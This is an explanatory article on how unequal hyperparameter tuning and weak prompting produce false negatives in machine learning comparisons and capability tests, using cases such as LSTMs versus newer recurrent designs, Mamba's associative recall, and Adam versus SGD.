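# False negatives from unequal tuning and weak elicitation in machine learning experiments

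## How unequal tuning makes a good idea look bad

Machine learning researchers judge a training method by training one model with it and another with an existing method, then comparing the two on the same test. They judge what a finished model can do by giving it tasks and counting how many it gets right. Both kinds of experiment can produce false negatives. A good training method can lose the comparison because the experimenter picked poor settings for it, and a capable model can fail the tasks because the experimenter asked in a way that didn't bring out the capability.

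Image classification from very few examples shows how large the effect can be. *Tune It or Don't Use It* (Brigato, Barz and colleagues, 2021) reports results for an ordinary neural network trained on 500 small photographs, 1% of a standard training set. The network classified about 46% of the test images correctly with typical default settings, and about 58% with the best settings found in a search. A new method that scored 52% would look six points better than the untuned network but six points worse than the tuned one. Brigato and colleagues write that most papers in this area had compared new methods with an untuned network. When they tuned everything on six datasets, the plain classifier, which those comparisons had underrated, beat seven of eight specialised methods from papers of 2017 to 2021 and was competitive with the eighth.

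*Hyperparameters* are settings that the experimenter chooses before training and that are not learned during it. The *learning rate*, which sets how far each training step moves the model's weights, causes most of the problems. The *candidate* is the idea, new or old, that the experimenter is evaluating, and the *baseline* is the method they compare it with.

A *null result* is an experiment that finds no benefit, effect or capability. It is a *false negative* if one actually exists. *Tuning asymmetry* is a difference in how well the experimenters chose the hyperparameters of the two methods. The *tuning gap* is the part of a measured difference that disappears once they tune both with equal care. *Under-elicitation* is the equivalent fault in tests of finished models, where the tester fails to bring out part of a model's capability.

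Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* for publishing more failures, and they give a stricter definition of a negative result for training methods. They start from the hypothesis that a proposed method is not significantly better than existing ones on some relevant set of problems, and they call a result negative when the experiment cannot reject that hypothesis. Failing to reject a hypothesis is weaker than showing that it is true, which is what equivalence tests are for. If the proposed method is badly tuned, the experiment will very reliably fail to reject the hypothesis.

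### Scientific, nuisance and fixed hyperparameters

Anyone who compares two methods has to decide how to handle the hyperparameters that aren't being compared. Google's *Deep Learning Tuning Playbook* (Godbole, Dahl and colleagues, 2023) sorts hyperparameters by their role in a given experiment, and its chapter *A scientific approach to improving model performance* works through examples.

A *scientific* hyperparameter is one whose effect the experimenter wants to measure. A *nuisance* hyperparameter is one the experimenter has to optimise separately for each value of the scientific hyperparameter to make the comparison fair. A *fixed* hyperparameter stays at one value throughout, so the conclusion may not hold at other values.

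Suppose an experiment tests whether a deeper network makes fewer errors. The number of layers is the scientific hyperparameter. The learning rate is a nuisance hyperparameter because its best value generally changes with the architecture, so each depth needs its own search. The activation function (the simple non-linear step inside each layer) can stay fixed if earlier experiments have shown that the best choice doesn't depend on depth. In a different experiment, the activation function might be the scientific hyperparameter.

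People most easily tune unequally by mistake when they compare two optimizers, the algorithms that turn gradients into weight changes. Adam and Nesterov momentum both have a hyperparameter called the learning rate, but the shared name is misleading. Google treats the two learning rates as different hyperparameters, whose ranges of good values are typically several orders of magnitude apart.

Nobody has enough compute to treat every hyperparameter as a nuisance and tune it. Trying to do so on a small budget is risky, because the more settings a researcher tries to tune, the more likely it is that the search will be too thin for some method and the conclusion will be wrong. So the advice is to fix a hyperparameter when the resulting caveat is a smaller burden than the search, and to be most reluctant to fix one that interacts with the thing under study. The photograph experiment has an example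 of fixing the wrong hyperparameter. Many papers did tune the learning rate but left weight decay, a pull towards small weights that discourages memorising, at a customary value between 0.00001 and 0.0001. With so few images the network needed a much stronger pull, and Brigato and colleagues found that tuning the learning rate alone left the result similarly far below the best. The best settings were also close to a region where training broke down altogether, so a cautious experimenter would tend to avoid them.

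### One learning rate for two methods

A *shared-setting comparison* runs both methods with the same hyperparameters. This looks careful because only one thing differs between the runs, but the hyperparameters usually come from the method that people already know how to run.

A small calculation shows what this can do. Let the loss (the training objective, lower is better) rise with the square of the distance from a method's best learning rate, with distance in powers of ten and a coefficient of 0.05:

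loss = best loss + 0.05 × (log₁₀ of the rate − log₁₀ of the best rate)²

Suppose the baseline reaches its best loss, 3.00, at a learning rate of 0.001. The candidate is better, with a best loss of 2.98, but it reaches that loss at a learning rate of 0.01.

| Learning rate | Baseline loss | Candidate loss | Candidate minus baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 for both (baseline's best) | 3.000 | 3.030 | +0.030 |
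| 0.002 for both | 3.005 | 3.004 | about 0 |
| 0.01 for both (candidate's best) | 3.050 | 2.980 | −0.070 |
| Each at its own best | 3.000 | 2.980 | −0.020 |

When both methods use the baseline's optimal learning rate, the candidate looks worse by 0.03, even though it is the better method. That rate is a factor of ten from the candidate's own optimum, and the resulting penalty of 0.05 outweighs its true advantage of 0.02. Doubling the shared rate produces a tie. At the candidate's optimal rate, the candidate wins, but by three and a half times its true advantage. A shared rate halfway between the two optima on a log scale gives the right answer, but an experimenter can only pick it after finding both optima, and by then it is no longer needed.

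At the baseline's best rate, the new method looks worse than the baseline if its penalty exceeds its true advantage. With these numbers, that happens once the two best rates differ by more than a factor of about 4.3. Smaller advantages are easier to reverse. For a true advantage of 0.005, a factor of a little over 2 is enough.

The 0.05 is a round number chosen for the example, and real curves are flatter or steeper, but the shape is a fair approximation near the minimum. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) locates best learning rates by fitting a quadratic in the logarithm of the rate to sweeps of a model with 208 million parameters. (A *sweep* is a series of runs that varies one or more hyperparameters over a chosen range.) However, *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026) found in its sweeps that the loss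 climbed faster when the learning rate was too low than when it was too high, and that a cubic fitted better than a quadratic. The candidate in the example runs at too low a learning rate, so if this asymmetry carries over, the symmetric formula probably understates the increase in its loss.

A tenfold gap between optima is also realistic. Lee, Basil and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling*, trained one small model with several optimizers on one task. The useful learning rates ran from about 2 to 86 for plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD, which follows the gradient directly) and from 0.01 to 0.16 for Adam. These ranges don't overlap, so any shared learning rate would have been unsuitable for at least one of the two. With separate tuning, the best achievable loss fell with the amount of data at practically the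 same pace for both, with a fitted exponent of 0.341 in each case. The model is a toy, a single layer that learns to copy a fixed teacher, and the exact distance between the ranges won't transfer to large language models. The same caution applies at full scale to low-rank fine-tuning, which adapts a trained model using relatively little compute.

Even for a single method, the best learning rate changes with the length of training. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling* found that it is inversely proportional to the number of training tokens (pieces of text) raised to the power 0.32. This implies a drop from about 0.015 in the paper's shortest runs, at 10.4 billion tokens, to about 0.006 in its longest, at 166.4 billion. A researcher who copied the best rate from the shortest runs to the longest would therefore set it 2.4 times too high. The size of the change can also depend on the optimizer.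 Lee and colleagues found that the best rate fell with more data under Adam but stayed almost flat under SGD, so in their model, rates tuned for both optimizers on a short run would not be equally good for a longer one.

Researchers still compare methods at shared settings, sometimes with an argument for doing so. In *Dobb*, Fong, Yu and Zhang (2026) compare their new optimizer, also called Dobb, with an existing one, Dion. They run both, without re-tuning, at a learning rate they chose for a third optimizer, AdamW. They argue that this rate should suit every method because a common scaling brings each method's updates to roughly the size that AdamW produces. On a language model with 1.56 billion parameters, Dobb reaches a loss of 2.476 and Dion 2.511, in versions that each cut the work by a factor of 16. But the scaling is too weak for the cut-down Dion. Its updates have a typical size of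 0.05, below the target range of 0.2 to 0.4, so it moves a quarter as far per step as full Dion does, much as if its learning rate had been lowered fourfold.

Fong and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the Dion paper also used one fixed learning rate. They tried a corrected scale for Dion on a much smaller model, but their main comparison keeps the shared learning rate. Dobb is far faster in their timings, which don't depend on the learning rate. The 0.035 difference in loss might depend on it, and if so, the comparison underrates Dion, the baseline.

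### Five trials against sixty

Tuning each method separately removes this problem and leaves another, because one method may get a much longer search.

Suppose two methods are equally easy to tune: 5% of the settings in each one's range are good, and the experimenter draws settings at random. Five draws all miss the good settings with probability 0.95⁵, or about 77%, and sixty draws all miss with probability 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. If the baseline gets sixty trials and the candidate gets five, roughly three times in four the baseline ends up with a good setting and the candidate doesn't. The reverse happens about 1% of the time.

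Good and bad is a crude division, and the effect is there without it. Take two methods that are equally good, in the sense that the score of a randomly chosen setting follows the same normal distribution for both. The best of 5 trials lies on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 50 lies 2.25 above it. The method with the longer search therefore looks better by about 1.1 standard deviations, and a candidate would have to be that much better across the board to draw level. The longer search also wins outright 91% of the time. Of the 55 runs, any one is as likely as any other to be the best, and 50 of them belong to the same method. (That last figure doesn't depend on the normal distribution at all.)

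In some respects, unequal tuning matters less in real searches than this suggests. Few people search blindly. Accuracy also has a ceiling, unlike the normal distribution, so the best scores from long searches bunch up near the top and the advantage of extra trials shrinks. A budget curve, which plots the best score so far against the number of trials, will show whether that has happened.

Equal trial counts also don't guarantee equal tuning, because a method with one more hyperparameter has a larger space to search and the same number of trials covers it more thinly. Brigato and colleagues set 100 or 250 trials depending on the dataset and included each specialised method's extra settings in the same search. This protocol is reasonable but, if anything, slightly favours the plain classifier.

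### The person who tunes

If people don't search blindly, the result should depend on who does the searching. Anand, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested this in an early user study, *Black Magic in Deep Learning*. They asked 31 people to choose the hyperparameters for an image classifier, SqueezeNet, on a ten-class dataset within 120 minutes. Everyone had the same hardware and the same *seed*, the number that fixes the randomness of a run. Participants didn't know the name of the dataset or the design of the network, so they couldn't look up a known recipe. They could set 15 hyperparameters. They had to choose values for four, and the other eleven came with common defaults. They could watch a run, stop it early and try again. The researchers then retrained the model ten times with each person's final choice, using different seeds, and measured accuracy on images not used in the tuning.

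Many settings worked badly. Across 320 chosen at random, accuracy averaged 42%, with a standard deviation of 24 points. People with more experience tended to do better. The rank correlation between months of deep-learning experience and final accuracy was 0.60, where 1 would mean that the more experienced person always did better. The eleven "experts" also needed fewer tries to reach a given accuracy, while the eight novices, going by their own comments, were mostly guessing. Even among the experts, final accuracy differed by as much as 5%, which is more than the improvement many papers claim for a new method.

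The evidence has some weaknesses. "Expert" meant only more than nine months of experience. The study covered one task and one network, and participants had two hours, less than a serious group would spend. The spread among experts also mixes skill with luck, since each person did the exercise once. The participants tried 463 combinations in total, about 15 each, and 15 random draws would miss the best 5% of settings 46% of the time. The distinction between skill and luck matters little to the reader of a published comparison, because either way the same model got a different score when a different person tuned it.

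Everyone in the study who started from the default values finished above 50%, which seems at odds with the photograph experiment. The defaults were a sound place to start, but Brigato and colleagues show that results can suffer when researchers stop there.

Anand and colleagues recommend that authors tune the baseline with the same effort as their own method, and report the settings for both. Equal effort is hard to arrange because the inventors of a method have usually spent months learning what works well for it, and often know the baseline only second-hand.

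### The error runs both ways

For that reason, an under-tuned baseline is probably the more common fault. It makes the new idea look better than it is and the old idea look worse. The bottom half of the table above shows this case, where a real improvement of 0.02 appears as 0.07 at the candidate's best rate. If the true advantage were zero, the same choice would have produced an apparent improvement of 0.05, which is a false positive for the new method and a false negative for the old one.

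When the new idea gets the poor settings instead of the baseline, the mistake leaves fewer traces. According to Karl and colleagues, a researcher whose method fails to beat the best existing one may quickly abandon it, because it is unlikely to be published. Other researchers are unlikely to re-test a method that was never published, whereas an unfairly beaten baseline appears in a published table where anyone can check it. A collection of corrected results is therefore likely to include more undertuned baselines than undertuned new methods, and the ratio isn't a guide to how often each mistake occurs.

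Karl and colleagues also consider the objection that failures shouldn't be published because a method may have failed only for lack of proper tuning. They reply that successes are open to the same doubt, since they may be due entirely to one lucky setting or a convenient choice of datasets. That seems right, but it doesn't make either kind of result trustworthy, and their remedy is careful protocols and reviewers who ask about them. They add that people tend to suspect tuning when a method succeeds and a programming error when it fails. A bug can produce a false negative just as a bad learning rate can, and tuning won't find it.

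A re-test that is fairer to the baseline can still be unfair to the methods it is compared with. Brigato and colleagues could not work out from the original paper how to implement the custom loss functions of one of the eight specialised methods they tested, so they ran its network with the ordinary loss. Their re-test therefore did not evaluate the method as its inventors intended it. They also ran all eight methods on common network designs, which makes the comparison cleaner but may have deprived some methods of conditions that suited them.

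### Elicitation

Once a model is trained, the learning rate is no longer a concern, but test results still depend on the experimenter's choices. *Elicitation* means getting a trained model to show what it can do. It covers the wording of the prompt, the number of worked examples in it, further training, and the *scaffold*, which is the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated turns. It also covers the *inference budget*, which is the amount of text or computing a model may use on a task before the tester stops it. In the tuning guide's terms, these are nuisance settings.

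The best-known statement of the problem comes from the writer Gwern Branwen, who was experimenting with GPT-3, then OpenAI's new language model. On 17 July 2020, he reminded other users that sampling (having the model generate text) "can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence" (Gwern, 2020). He added that in the overwhelming majority of cases where GPT-3 had failed him, he eventually found a prompt and settings that worked.

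The same sentence is a heading in *GPT 3*, Gwern's long page about the model. He argues that the question is whether any prompt works, and that one prompt's failure proves little. He compares this to IQ tests for children. A child can very easily do badly on purpose but is unlikely to do well by accident, so a psychologist who tests a frightened or bored child learns almost nothing from a low score.

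Weak prompts made GPT-3 look less capable than it was on two tasks. On Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, OpenAI's GPT-3 paper reported a score below chance. Better prompts raised it above 70%, compared with 85% for the best specialised system. On French-to-English translation, the paper's prompt with ten worked examples did worse than one that just gave the French and asked for the English, apparently because the model treated the examples as a story to continue. The second case shows that a prompt can be weak even when testers have put effort into it.

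As in any search, one success shows that something exists, but a failure rules out only the places searched. If one prompt in twenty would draw out a capability, five prompts picked at random will all miss it 77% of the time, by the same calculation as before.

Taken literally, though, the remark would make every claim of incapacity impossible to test, since there is always another prompt to try. It also slightly overstates how well a success proves a capability. Word in Context has two possible answers, so a single correct one could be a guess, and if a tester tries hundreds of prompts and reports the best score, some of that score will be luck. A prompt can also give the answer away. A failed search supports only the limited claim that a certain amount and kind of effort did not find the capability. How strongly this suggests that the model lacks the capability depends on whether the same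 effort would have found it in a model known to have it.

Deciding how much effort is enough is harder in a capability test than in a comparison of training methods. Someone comparing two methods can at least aim for equal effort on both, but someone testing whether a model can do a task has nothing to match their effort against.

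## Recurrent networks judged obsolete, then unable to recall

In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) aimed for equal effort by tuning three kinds of language model with the same automatic search. The oldest kind, a baseline that earlier comparisons had underrated, performed better than the two newer kinds that had apparently overtaken it.

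That baseline was the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, from 1997. It is a recurrent network, which reads a text one word at a time and updates a fixed-size list of numbers, its state, that must hold everything the network will need later. Gates control how much of the old state the LSTM keeps at each word and how much new information it adds. One of the newer designs, from *Recurrent Highway Networks* (2016), puts the state through several processing steps for every word. The other came from a program that tried thousands of designs and learned which ones did well. Melis and colleagues call this design NAS, for neural architecture search.

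The usual measure for such models is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per word. A model with a perplexity of 60 is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among 60 equally likely words, so lower is better. The main test was the Penn Treebank, a small collection with 929,000 training words and a vocabulary of 10,000, according to *Restricted Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019).

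On this test, the best published LSTM of comparable size had a perplexity of 69.0, against 65.4 for the highway network and 64.0 for NAS. *Recurrent Highway Networks* compared its score with the best published results of others, and obtained the 65.4 after further adjusting the weight decay of its own best model.

### The same search for each architecture

Melis and colleagues used Vizier, a Google tuning program that uses a statistical model of the results so far to pick the next settings to try. It searched over the learning rate, weight decay, three kinds of dropout (randomly switching off connections during training to discourage memorising) and the share of parameters used to represent words. LSTMs with several layers had one more dropout setting to tune. They matched the models' total parameter counts, at 10 million and again at 24 million, and ran each search until it stopped improving.

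| Architecture | Perplexity as first published | Re-tuned, 10 million parameters | Re-tuned, 24 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 (28 million parameters) | 59.6 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 (24 million) | 63.5 | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 (25 million) | 62.7 | 59.7 |

The LSTM improved by 10.7 points, the highway network by 3.2 and NAS by 4.3. The highway network had led the LSTM by 3.6 points and now trailed it by 3.9. Melis and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the highway network's inventors had already tuned it more extensively, which they call nearly unavoidable when someone is developing a model. NAS had less room to improve because its inventors had used similar regularisation and a grid search.

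Some of the LSTM's 10.7-point gain comes from a change to the architecture rather than from better values for existing settings such as learning rates and dropout. The search could insert a layer that shrinks the network's output before it predicts a word, which improved some of the shallower models by 2 to 5 points on the Penn Treebank. The comparison is still fair because all the architectures had this option.

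Results on a second dataset, Wikitext-2, isolate the effect of tuning more cleanly. Earlier papers had reused settings tuned on the Penn Treebank. When Melis and colleagues did the same with a one-layer LSTM of 24 million parameters, it reached a perplexity of 76.3 (lower is better). When they tuned it on Wikitext-2 itself, it reached 65.9. The highway network and NAS, also tuned on Wikitext-2, reached 75.6 and 69.8, so an LSTM with the reused settings would have looked like the worst of the three.

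### How firm the reversal is

The researchers measured noise by retraining their best models with different seeds. Chance variation was about 0.4 points of perplexity on the Penn Treebank and 0.5 on Wikitext-2. Much of it remained even with the same seed, because the hardware adds numbers in a varying order. After also allowing for the finite test set, they treated a gap of 1.0 as robust. The highway network's deficit is well above that threshold, but the LSTM's 1.4-point lead over NAS at 24 million parameters is only just above it.

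The comparison also favoured the LSTM a little, because it took the best of three LSTM depths on the Penn Treebank (one, two and four layers) but tried only one depth for each rival. The highway network had five processing steps, where the published one had ten. At 10 million parameters this hardly matters, since even the worst of the three LSTMs, at 60.8, beats both rivals. At 24 million, the one-layer LSTM scored 59.5 against 59.7 for NAS, which is a tie. The evidence that the LSTM was not obsolete is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it was the best.

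Melis and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out that their set-up favours LSTMs, and that they did not account for the uncertainty left in the tuner's statistical model. In their third test, which predicts text character by character, the LSTM did not overtake the highway network, and the two were practically level. They had trained for only about a tenth as long as the highway network's inventors, and their version of it did slightly worse than the published one. However, a separate group working at the same time got an LSTM down to 57.3 on the Penn Treebank, so the LSTM's strong results are unlikely to come from a quirk of one laboratory's code.

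Even with only six or seven hyperparameters, the searches needed thousands of training runs. The tuner took about 1,500 trials for a four-layer LSTM. A plain grid with five values for each of six hyperparameters would take 5⁶, or 15,625, trials (the paper has 6⁵, "nearly 8000", apparently a slip). Even then, it would be expected only to get within 3 points of the best perplexity, an error about as large as the differences between the architectures. Melis and colleagues admit that they have no practical remedy beyond reliable baselines. They suggest "leagues" with fixed computing budgets, and ask authors to report when a model works only in a narrow range of settings.

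### The recall test

Transformers replaced LSTMs anyway. A transformer uses attention, which compares every token with the earlier ones, so it can access any earlier part of the text directly. The computation needed for these comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. Newer recurrent models, including the state-space model Mamba, avoid this by returning to a fixed-size state, but they may lose information from earlier in the text.

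In an associative recall test, the model sees a list of pairs such as A 6, I 9, C 7, P 1, then a key such as C, and has to produce 7. The pairs change with every example, so it can't memorise them in training. Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023), in *Zoology*, made the test harder by asking for several keys per sequence and using a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. Recall matters in real text, where failures to recall earlier word pairs accounted for 82% of the average gap between attention and several alternatives that need less compute.

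Attention solved the test at every sequence length with a width of 64 (the number of values the model uses to represent each token). Its rivals, including Hyena, H3 and RWKV, seemed to need a width at least equal to the sequence length. If so, most of their apparent efficiency on long texts would be illusory. *Zoology* tried four learning rates between 0.0001 and 0.01 for every architecture and reported the best result.

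Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *When recalling in-context, Transformers are not SSMs* (presented earlier at a conference workshop as *Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models*), reran the original code with those four rates and then with a finer set. A two-layer transformer did well across a wide range of rates. Hyena and Mamba scored close to zero at most rates but reached near-perfect accuracy at particular values, which the original four could miss. Mamba was not in the *Zoology* paper, but a blog post by the same group had reported some trials in which it seemed to struggle with long sequences. With the finer sweep, it solved sequences much longer than its width, so in this case the new method had been underrated.

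### Why a coarse sweep hurts only one side

Each method in *Zoology* got the same four trials, so this is not a case of one method getting a longer search. The trouble is the distance between trials. Four rates spaced evenly on a log scale from 0.0001 to 0.01 are a factor of 4.6 apart. Suppose a method works only inside a band of learning rates that lies somewhere in that range, with every position equally likely. The chance that at least one trial falls inside the band depends on its width:

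| Highest working rate divided by lowest | Four rates | Eight rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 26% | 62% |
| 2 | 45% | 100% |
| 3 | 72% | 100% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% |

The band widths are invented for illustration. A method with a tenfold band gets its full score whether the sweep has four learning rates or eight. A method with a twofold band fails more than half the time with four rates and never with eight. Going from four rates to eight therefore changes the verdict only on the second method, which is the pattern Okpekpe and Orvieto found. Repeating the runs with more seeds would not help, because a model at the wrong learning rate fails every time. The small error bars then make the failure look like solid evidence.

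The LSTM, by contrast, needed more searching than it had received. It was not especially sensitive to its settings, since most settings in a fair-sized neighbourhood of the best one came within 3 points of it in Melis and colleagues' searches. Mamba needed a sweep with smaller steps, and giving it the same sweep as the transformer caused the error. A researcher who checks only that the number of trials is equal would catch the LSTM's problem but miss Mamba's.

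A method that works only in a narrow band of learning rates has a practical disadvantage, because someone has to search for that band, and nobody sweeps eight learning rates at the scale of a large language model. But being hard to train is different from being unable to recall, since the first problem calls for a better optimizer or starting point and the second for a different architecture.

### What tuning did not repair

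Even with the finer sweep, Okpekpe and Orvieto found a sizeable gap between Hyena and attention at small widths. With one layer and sequences of 256 tokens, Mamba solved the task at a width of 64, while Hyena solved it only at 1,024. The *Zoology* claim that width must grow with sequence length therefore seems to hold for Hyena, at least in one-layer models, but not for Mamba. The re-test used only artificial tasks, so it does not address the *Zoology* result on real text, where an attention model with 70 million parameters beat a Hyena model with 1.4 billion at predicting the words that require recall.

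A fixed-size state can also store only a limited amount of information, however well the model is tuned. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) derives how the state and the token representations must grow with the vocabulary.

The choice of depth and width can also make a comparison misleading. Okpekpe and Orvieto compared a transformer of 150 million parameters with Mamba models of the same size on a related task, copying a string. Mamba copied 16% correctly when they reached that size by adding layers, but copied everything, as the transformer did, when they added width instead. Matching parameter counts, as Melis and colleagues did, was not enough for a fair comparison here.

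### Later tests of recall

Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, swept learning rates from 0.00003 to 0.03 for every architecture, on a version of the task with one question per sequence. At a width of 256, attention gave the right answer an average probability of 100%, Mamba 90% and Hyena 30%, while H3 never reached 2%. This agrees with the mixed verdict above, since Mamba comes close to attention and some of the others fail even after a wide sweep.

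The two studies disagree about why Mamba succeeds. Mamba contains a short convolution, which mixes each token with the few before it. Arora, Rathi and colleagues found that Mamba fails without it, while Okpekpe and Orvieto removed it and still got 98%. *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* (Boesch and Wee, 2026) examined whether tuning could explain the conflict. The paper is preliminary and has not been peer reviewed, and its models have about 29,000 parameters.

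Their answer depends on the model. One recurrent design without a convolution rose from 0.518 to 0.870 once they tuned its learning rate, which shrank the benefit of adding the convolution from 0.47 to about 0.13. A stripped-down Mamba-2 (Mamba's successor) never got above 0.172. But they tried only three learning rates for these models, roughly a factor of three apart. That sweep could miss the right setting for a method that works only in a narrow range of learning rates, so the Mamba-2 result is weaker evidence than it looks.

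They also compared the official Mamba-2 with the first design, this time with its convolution:

| Learning rate | Mamba-2 recall | Rival's recall | Rival's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.867 | 0.967 | +0.100 |
| 0.003 | 0.955 | 1.000 | +0.045 |
| 0.01 | 0.606 | 0.330 | −0.276 |

Both models do best at 0.003, where Mamba-2's deficit is slightly under half its original size. At 0.01, training becomes unstable and the ranking reverses.

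Another of their results was a false negative that had little to do with the learning rate, so even a fine learning-rate sweep might not have corrected it. When they placed four pairs before a long run of distracting tokens, every recurrent model scored at chance and attention scored perfectly, which seemed to show a limit of the architecture. But the same recurrent design solved the task in 7 of 10 runs when they varied the distance between the pairs and the question during training. Without that change, it had solved the task in 1 of 10 runs, even when they asked more questions per sequence.

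Current practice is uneven. *Naju* (2026) still tries four learning rates per model on the recall test and reports the best single seed, so a lucky seed can raise a model's score. It attributes its own model's drop at large widths mainly to badly scaled optimisation, after correcting some of the learning rates improved the score. *Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models* (2026) trains every model at a learning rate of 0.001 on its easier settings. On the hardest, it tries 0.0005, 0.001 and 0.002 for each model, and its new models beat three Mamba baselines. These rates are spaced closely enough, but they span only a factor of four, and the rate at which Mamba-2 did best for Boesch and Wee lies outside that range.

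## Optimizers judged worse than their rivals: Adam, plain gradient descent and constant weight decay

The recall tests went wrong mostly because of one hyperparameter, the learning rate. Optimizers have several hyperparameters, so comparing two of them offers more chances to make the same tuning mistake. Researchers have wrongly judged Adam to be worse than plain gradient descent, and the reverse.

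Each batch of training examples yields a gradient g for every weight w, which gives the direction and steepness in which the loss rises. Optimizers differ in how they turn g into a change of the weight. Plain gradient descent (SGD) subtracts the gradient times the learning rate η. Momentum uses a running average m of recent gradients instead, so that movements back and forth cancel out:

m ← βm + (1 − β)g

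w ← w − ηm

Many programs keep a running sum rather than an average, which only rescales η. Adam, from 2014, keeps the same average (with β₁ for β) and adds a second one, v, of the squared gradients. It then divides by the square root of v:

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − αm / (√v + ε)

Here α is Adam's learning rate. The division gives weights with small gradients a bigger multiplier than weights with large ones, and optimizers that do this are called adaptive. The small number ε (epsilon), usually 10⁻⁸, prevents division by zero. Adam also corrects both averages for having started at zero, which matters only early in training.

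### A search that covered SGD and only part of Adam

Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017), in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*, claimed that adaptive optimizers generalise worse than SGD, meaning that they do worse on new data even when they fit the training data equally well. They favoured SGD, the older method, over Adam, which was already the default in many software packages. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, SGD misclassified 7.65% of the test images, compared with 9.60% for the best adaptive method, Adam's close relative RMSProp. Five runs of each had standard deviations below 0.2 points, so chance doesn't explain the gap. The evidence from three language tasks was weaker. On one of them, sentence parsing, SGD scored 91.24 and Adam 91.11.

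Their tuning was better than most. They gave each optimizer its own grid of at least five learning rates, extended the grid if the best rate lay at either end, and also tuned how the rate fell during training. They left everything else at the software's defaults because a full search was infeasible and these two choices had mattered most. This search covered almost all of plain SGD's settings but only some of Adam's, because β₁, β₂ and ε stayed at their defaults.

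Wilson and colleagues also gave a mathematical argument, using a constructed classification problem in which only three features of a new example matter: its label y, which is +1 or −1, and two features that always equal 1. The adaptive methods give all three features the same positive weight τ. The score of a new example is then τ(y + 2), which is positive for either label, so the model classifies every example as positive. If the two classes are nearly balanced, it is wrong almost half the time, while SGD makes no errors. The proof is sound, but it sets ε to zero, and the value of ε turned out to matter.

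Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019), in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, reran the CIFAR-10 experiment with the original code. When they tuned only the initial learning rate, they reproduced the original result, in which Adam and RMSProp did worse. When they also tuned momentum and ε, using 24 exploratory and 16 final trials per optimizer, SGD, momentum, RMSProp and Adam reached nearly identical test errors. Their final search range for Adam's ε ran from 10⁶ to 10¹⁰, at least 14 orders of magnitude above the default of 10⁻⁸.

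### Why a large epsilon turns Adam into momentum

At such values ε swamps √v. Suppose √v is 0.1 for one weight and 0.001 for another. With ε at 10⁻⁸, Adam multiplies the first weight's average gradient by 10α and the second's by 1,000α, a hundredfold difference. With ε at 1, the multipliers are 0.91α and 0.999α. With ε at a million, they agree to about one part in ten million, and both are practically α/ε. The update has become

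w ← w − (α/ε)m

which is momentum with a learning rate of α/ε. (A suitable learning-rate schedule absorbs the early correction.)

For every setting of momentum, some setting of Adam approximates it as closely as anyone likes, and SGD is momentum with β = 0. Choi and colleagues call this an inclusion relationship. The best setting of Adam therefore can't be worse than the best setting of momentum or SGD. If a study finds that Adam does clearly worse than momentum, its search missed a better setting of Adam.

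That setting is easy to miss because Adam's learning rate, α, has to increase in proportion to ε. With ε at a million, Adam needs a learning rate of 100,000 to imitate momentum with a learning rate of 0.1. The Adam grid that Wilson and colleagues used on the photographs ran from 0.00005 to 0.005. With ε at a million, those rates would have been too small for the model to learn. Choi and colleagues avoided this problem by searching over ε and the ratio α/ε.

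If Adam ties with momentum by imitating it, the tie isn't evidence for adaptive step sizes. But the gap also closed without imitation in Choi and colleagues' own code, where tuning only the learning rate and its schedule, with the other optimizer settings as Wilson and colleagues had them, brought all four optimizers level within the error bars. On some tasks Adam was better. In training a transformer language model, it needed 60% as many steps as momentum to reach a target error, and a quarter as many as SGD to match SGD's final result. The best ε for adaptive methods spanned ten orders of magnitude across four tasks, so no single default would have suited them all.

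The 2017 measurements still describe Adam as many people ran it, with default settings and a simple decay of the learning rate. The conclusion about adaptive methods in general doesn't follow from them.

### The price of a wider search

The inclusion argument applies to optimizers at their best settings, and finding those settings takes trials. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that Adam may need more tuning than momentum because it has more hyperparameters. Fewer than 20 trials were often enough in their final search spaces, but they had relied on their own experience and a round of exploratory runs to choose those spaces.

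Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, measured how much the choice of search space matters. The paper introduces AlgoPerf, a benchmark that scores optimizers by how quickly they reach a fixed error on eight tasks. (George Dahl is also an author of Choi and colleagues' paper and of Google's tuning guide, so the three sources are not independent.) The experiment used only AdamW, a version of Adam that handles weight decay separately. The team defined a narrow search space wholly inside a broad one, ran 100 settings from each, and simulated a researcher limited to 20 trials.

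| | Narrow space | Broad space |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.0002 to 0.005 | 0.000005 to 0.02 |
| Weight decay | 0.02 to 0.5 | 0.000005 to 2 |
| 1 − β₁ | 0.1 | 0.001 to 1 |
| Image error, convolutional network | 23.3% | 24.3% |
| Image error, vision transformer | 22.0% | 23.6% |
| Translation score (higher is better) | 31.35 | 31.00 |

With unlimited trials, the broad space would do at least as well as the narrow one, since it contains every setting in it. With 20 trials it did worse on all eight tasks, though only very slightly on two of them. This is because, on a log scale, the narrow ranges for learning rate and weight decay cover just under 10% of the broad ones, so only about two of the 20 trials land in them.

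The optimizer was the same in both columns, yet the image errors differ by a point or more. A reported gain of that size over AdamW could therefore come entirely from a poor search space for the baseline. Dahl and colleagues conclude that the tuning procedure, including the search space, is part of the method. On this view, "AdamW" names a family of methods, and it can be compared with another optimizer only when its search and number of trials are stated.

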